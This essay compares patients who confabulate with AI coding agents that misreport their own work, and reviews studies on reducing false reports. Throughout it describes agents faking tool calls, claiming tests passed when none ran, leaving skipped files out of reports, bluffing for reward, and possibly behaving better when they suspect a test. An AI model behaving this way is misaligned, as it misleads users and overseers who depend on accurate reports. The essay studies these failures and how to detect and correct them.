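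The log must be stored where the agent can't change it. Smyth and colleagues cite a case in which agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave better if it suspects a test, as Fable 5.2 did when peralice told it that it was in a benchmark. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by giving neutral instructions and asking no questions afterwards. Most of the tests proposed here need questions, which could raise suspicion because few real users quiz an agent about steps it never took. Researchers should therefore save the agent's ordinary report before anything unusual happens, so that the questions cannot affect it. Suspicion might still affect the agent's answers.

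A model can register that it is in a test without saying so in its written reasoning. DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned no test in any of 101 runs on the chart program, but this doesn't rule out suspicion. A better check is to tell some agents plainly that they are in a test. If this greatly reduces false reports, the agents that weren't told probably were not behaving as though they were in a test. If it changes nothing, that could mean either that suspicion doesn't affect false reports or that all the agents were already suspicious.

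### How many runs

Twenty runs of a task, as in OverclaimBench, give only a rough estimate of how often an agent makes false reports. If 8 of 20 runs end in a false report, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 22% to 61%. If 40 of 100 do, the interval is about 31% to 50%. Researchers would need about 80 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 40% to 20%.

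Some of the tests can only begin once an agent has made a false report. If it does so in 4.6% of runs, the rate Anthropic found for dishonest code summaries by Fable 5, collecting 100 false reports would take about 2,200 runs. Models that misreport often would need fewer runs, but the results may not apply to newer models.

It is also easy to count the same evidence many times. Suppose 20 agents each answer 30 questions about their sessions. That gives 600 answers, but answers from the same session tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 600 answers carry about as much information as

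600 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 88

independent ones. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* handled this problem by resampling whole reports when it estimated its uncertainty, which kept the claims from each report together. Copies of one transcript need the same treatment. A hundred copies can show precisely how an agent behaves after one particular session, but not how it behaves in general. The researchers would need many sessions, with different bugs and different programs.

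### One task for people and models

Researchers have mostly given patients and models different tasks, so a difference in their results may come from the tasks. Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose a shared procedure in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, a thesis plan that reports no results. The procedure is inspired by the DRM procedure but is meant to test long-term memory and people's judgement of their own answers. Participants would receive ambiguous or misleading cues to check before responding, for example by judging where a memory came from. The researchers would measure people's reaction times, accuracy and mental effort, and give models parallel tasks. They expect models to confabulate more when a prompt is vague or ambiguous.

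Šardi and Repovš's procedure would at least let us compare error rates on similar questions. Reaction times are harder to compare, because a model's speed depends on its hardware and settings. Their account of models also concerns missing training data or a poor understanding of the context, so we may learn little from the procedure about an agent that misreports its own work.

A version for comparison with agents could have people do a routine computer job in which some steps fail and others are interrupted, write a report, and then take the same quizzes as the agent. This would measure how often healthy people claim to have finished a step that failed, which none of the agent studies can measure. But a person questioned an hour later relies on memory, while an agent may still have the whole log in its context. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to give people the log or take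 it away from the agent.

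## Treating confabulation and reducing false reports

Patients who act on false memories need someone to watch them. At a hospital in Granada, Spain, some patients who could walk tried to leave for work. Others tried to get up despite weak or paralysed limbs, so staff restrained them to prevent falls. Supervision kept these patients safe, but they went on confabulating for months.

A hospital team found only two published treatments for confabulation, each tried on a single patient. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes both. In 2000, Dayus and van den Broek treated a man who often swore and confabulated. They gave him a hand-held clicker and rewarded him each time he noticed he had sworn and pressed it. They thought poor self-monitoring caused both problems, so practice at catching one should reduce the other. After 51 sessions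 over three months, he was confabulating less.

In 2002, Del Grosso and colleagues had a patient keep a diary, then compared the confabulations in it with reality and confronted the patient with the differences. The patient improved after 76 sessions over three months, but was also receiving ordinary rehabilitation. Some patients can't write, and others see no use in a diary because they are unaware that anything is wrong.

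### A controlled trial in Granada

Mónica Triviño and three colleagues at the hospital and the University of Granada designed a shorter treatment and tested it on 20 patients, all of whom had acted on their confabulations. Half had had a stroke on the right side of the brain, and most of the others had a head injury or an aneurysm. The researchers excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, so the trial provides little evidence about patients like C, who had Korsakoff's syndrome.

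Ten patients had nine sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited. In each session the patient learned twelve items, such as a picture of a guitar, a short news story, an animal to imagine or a photograph of the patient at a wedding. The patient recalled the items immediately and again ten minutes later, and said where each one had come from. The therapist then checked every error against the original material and showed the patient that material again. She also told patients that "not answering is better than guessing".

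Both groups took the same three tests before and after the three weeks. The tests involved no feedback and used different material from the treatment. The table gives the average number of responses per patient.

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
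| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Wrong source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

Confabulations fell from 58% of the treated patients' answers to 16%. The therapist had advised these patients to say "I don't know", but their improvement did not come from saying it more often. The patients still waiting for treatment left fewer questions unanswered the second time, but most of their extra answers were wrong. Five of them later had the treatment and averaged 11.0 confabulations afterwards.

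The benefits seem to have extended beyond the tests. Of the 15 patients who eventually had the treatment, 13 stopped acting on confabulations, and relatives reported fewer arguments. But the patients' memory hardly changed, and they could still recall only about two of 16 words after a delay. Like F, the receptionist who stopped confabulating within a month, they remained amnesic.

The effect was large, but the trial was small and had serious weaknesses. The researchers first alternated patients between the groups as they arrived, then put people from the city of Granada in the waiting group and people from elsewhere in the treatment group, so assignment was not random. The therapist who recorded the answers knew which group each patient was in. The researchers also analysed the results from the first six patients in each group before recruiting the rest, and registered the trial only after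 they had the final results.

The waiting group had no sessions with a therapist, so we can't tell whether the checked feedback helped or whether practice and attention would have been enough. Evidence that the improvement lasted is also limited. Three patients averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, and the researchers tested only one patient after nine months and one after eighteen.

Triviño and colleagues think consistent correction was important. Relatives also correct patients, but they can seldom prove they are right, and patients may respond by inventing an explanation. The researchers suspect that such irregular correction can even increase confabulation.

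### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

The nearest equivalent for AI models is to train them on tasks they can't do and reward them for saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training on coding tasks that needed a network connection or hardware the model didn't have, tasks in which the browsing tool returned errors, and questions about missing images.

OpenAI then tested GPT-5 on similar problems. It gave deceptive responses in 17% of the coding tasks, 11% of the tasks with broken browsing tools and 9% of the questions about missing images. Rates for the older o3 model ranged from 47% to 87%. In realistic conversations, OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 4.8% of o3's.

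The first three tests closely resembled the training, so they don't show how far the improvement extends. On a broader set of unanswerable questions, the share the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. The fall in realistic conversations is better evidence of a general effect, although the two models differed in other ways.

Later OpenAI models still make many false reports. On OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested left 219 reviews incomplete and disclosed this in only 14 of them. Even if OpenAI trained these models as it had trained GPT-5, training a model to report a broken tool may not teach it to report skipped files.

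OpenAI's tests of newer models cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to users and exceeded its instructions more than GPT-5.5 did on coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. Even the most common kind of misbehaviour occurred in only about a quarter of a percent of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The flags also cover other problems, so false reports may have fallen by more or less than that.

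### How much honesty should earn

A reward for honesty can be too small to work, or so large that it causes new errors. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied both problems in small models. In one task, a model reads a short program and says whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns *r* points if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* points without any check, so a model that bluffs by calling a buggy program correct always earns them.

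Suppose the model finds a valid input with probability *p* when it tries. The honest answer then earns *pr* points on average, so honesty should survive training when

*pr* / *b* > 1

For one of the code models, *p* was 0.735, so if a bluff earned one point, a confirmed bug would have to earn more than about 1.36. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, and no model trained above the threshold ended up bluffing on nearly everything.

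Rewards far above the threshold made the models worse. When *pr* was three times *b*, two code models learned to report bugs so readily that they recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

An agent can also falsely report failure if nobody checks. Suppose finishing a task earns one point, a false claim of success earns nothing, and saying "I couldn't do it" always earns 0.4. A model that would succeed three times in ten, but can't tell when it has failed, then earns more on average by giving up at once. Training only on impossible tasks would hide this problem, because giving up is always the right answer to them. Developers need to include tasks that the model can finish and, where possible, check whether an admission of failure is true.

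Consistent checking mattered in these experiments too. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a random reward for honest answers that had the same average value at the start. They set the reward slightly below the threshold and trained a model on logic problems four times with each method. All four runs with the checker recovered from an early fall and ended with 68% to 85% honest answers, while all four with random rewards collapsed into bluffing.

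This result probably came from how the rewards changed during training, so it may not support checking every error a patient makes. As the model got better at proving its honest answers, the checker gave it larger rewards for honesty. Random rewards did not increase as the model improved.

### A correction and a gradient update

A patient in Granada heard which answers were wrong, saw the evidence and could try to be more careful next time. A model trained by reinforcement learning gets no such explanation. In the method that Bottman and Oblomkov used, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the software identifies those that scored above average. The software then makes a gradient update, a small change to the model's internal numbers that makes those attempts more likely. When the model later works for a user, its context contains no record of the correction.

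Pointing out an error during a session is closer to what the therapist did. If a user shows the coding agent the error message from its failed test command, the agent can use that message in its next reply. But the correction does not change the model, so it has no effect on the next session unless the software saves it.

A therapist can also give a patient an answer that he would never have produced himself. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally. If *h* is the probability that the model answers honestly, Bottman and Oblomkov show that a group of *n* attempts at one problem pushes the model towards honesty with an average strength of

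(*n* − 1) × *h*(1 − *h*) × (average reward for honesty − average reward for the bluff)

With eight attempts and a difference of one point, the push is 1.75 when the model is honest half the time, but only about 0.07 when it is honest once in a hundred attempts. A large reward for admissions would therefore have little effect at first on a model that almost never makes them. Developers can avoid this problem by first training the model on examples of admissions.

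Training can also change behaviour that it does not reward. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), Feng, Goodman and colleagues began with a small model that had learned from examples to admit failure. In 20 separate runs, they trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

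The differences could arise late and by chance. The researchers took one half-trained model and continued its training ten times, changing only the random choices in its attempts. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the share of failures that each of the ten models admitted ranged from 11% to 88%. A developer who retrains an honest model for some other purpose can't assume it will stay honest.

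Feng and colleagues reduced this variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, although their smaller models then solved fewer puzzles. Models also admitted failure more often and more consistently when the researchers inserted the paragraph break that had come before admissions in the training examples. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make admissions more consistent. These results are what we would expect if admitting failure is partly a writing habit. By contrast, proof of the error was supposed to be the main part of the treatment for the patients in Granada.

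A gradient update can also change a model's answers without removing the relevant information from the model. After some of Bottman and Oblomkov's models had learned to bluff on logic problems, a probe fitted before that training could still read the right answer from their internal activity. Similarly, a model might make fewer false reports because it has learned when to write an admission, without getting better at detecting its failures.

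### A separate reward for owning up

The man with the clicker earned a reward for noticing that he had sworn, so he had no reason to hide it. OpenAI has tried a similar arrangement with models. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes asking a model to follow its answer with a confession, a second message that lists what a good answer should have done and whether the model's own answer did it. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the original answer.

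A model could still try to fool the judge that grades its confession, but Barak and colleagues think honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a false denial fools the judge half the time. An honest confession then earns more on average if the judge confirms it more than half the time, which should be easy when the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting such failures during training. The same judge graded the confessions, but their accuracy still rose to nearly 100%. In one confession, the model reported that its first sentence did not seem to have 12 words, despite the label.

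However, confessions failed more often when the model had been confused than when it had broken the rules on purpose. The method should therefore work better on a model that lies than on one that confabulates. If the coding agent treats its claim about the tests as true, it has nothing to confess until something makes it look at the log again. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the confession form honestly and still leave out a problem the form doesn't cover.

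Learning to admit one kind of error may help with others. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more willing to admit hidden goals. It also warns that confession training changes the same weights (internal numbers) that the model uses for its ordinary work, which could make that work worse. Its own method puts an honest "personality" in a small set of extra weights, which the software switches on only when a report is needed.

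### Linking each claim to a record

A therapist can compare a patient's diary with reality, but the patient has to write it. An agent's transcript is a better record because the surrounding software stores the tool results. A claim-to-evidence ledger links each claim in a report to the action or tool result in the transcript that supports it. For the coding agent, it might look like this.

| Claim | Linked record | Result of the check |
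|---|---|---|
| "I changed the date function" | The edit to the file | Supported |
| "All tests pass" | The test command | Contradicted, because no tests ran |
| "The bug is fixed" | None | Unsupported |

An ordinary program could make the second check without judging how confident the report sounds. It should also confirm that the tests ran after the last edit, since an earlier result may no longer apply.

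A ledger would catch overclaims more easily than omissions. An agent that opened 80 of 300 files could list those 80, link each to a tool result and never mention the other 220. The software could prevent this by adding its own count of opened files to the report, much as Smyth and colleagues counted them for their benchmark. The software must also write the records itself. Cavale's coding agent learned to write lines listing tools it had never called.

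There is little direct evidence on how well ledgers work. The closest comes from the benchmark of failed tools, where models had to fill in four labelled fields, including one for evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that with these fields, each model falsely reported success in 2% or less of its replies. When the models were simply told not to make unsupported claims, two of them still falsely reported success in about 20% of replies. But the models wrote the evidence field themselves, and no program checked it before the user saw the reply. A real ledger might catch the remaining errors, or it might produce reports full of links that don't support the claims beside them.

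### Checking the final state

Supervision protects a patient whatever the cause of the confabulation, and an independent check can protect an agent's user in the same way. For example, a program can look for a refund in the database before a customer reads that it has gone through, and the company's software can run the tests before a programmer reads that they all pass. Such checks catch lies as well as honest errors. They also catch false successes that a ledger would miss, such as when an agent correctly reports a misleading test result.

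In tasks where Advani's simulated customers could check the result themselves, agents falsely reported success in only 3% of failures, although other differences between the tasks may explain this. Many jobs are harder to check. A second reviewer, for example, would have to read hundreds of files to confirm an agent's security audit. In those cases a company can check a sample of runs, perhaps using a simple detector like Advani's to choose the most suspicious ones.

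Checking the result, for example in the database, is a stronger safeguard than reading a model's written reasoning, because the check works equally well whatever the reasoning contains. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools in OpenAI's products, but it also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

Like supervision, a final check limits the harm from false reports without making the agent more honest. If developers also used the results in training, the agent could become more honest, because false claims receive less reward when graders catch more of them.

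### Counting silence separately

Triviño and colleagues counted correct and missing answers as well as confabulations, so we can see that the treated patients remembered more and were not just keeping quiet. If the researchers had counted only confabulations, a treatment that taught patients to say nothing would have looked perfect.

Studies of agents need the same three counts. Suppose two training methods each reduce a model's false reports from 30 to 10 in every 100 jobs:

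| | Correct report | False report | Refusal or no clear report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| After method A | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| After method B | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Method A turned false reports into correct ones. Method B mostly made the model give fewer reports, and a fifth of those it still gave were false, compared with a ninth under method A. A truthful statement that the tests did not run counts as a correct report, because it tells the user what happened. Researchers should also count finished jobs, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by doing no work and reporting that accurately.

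A model can look accurate because it leaves the gaps in its work out of its reports. On OverclaimBench, Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of explicit overclaims, but it misled users more often than Claude Opus 5 did because it usually didn't mention those gaps.

Such a test must include jobs that succeeded as well as jobs that failed. A benchmark in which every tool fails, like Zhu and colleagues', can't show whether a model also denies finishing work it has done.
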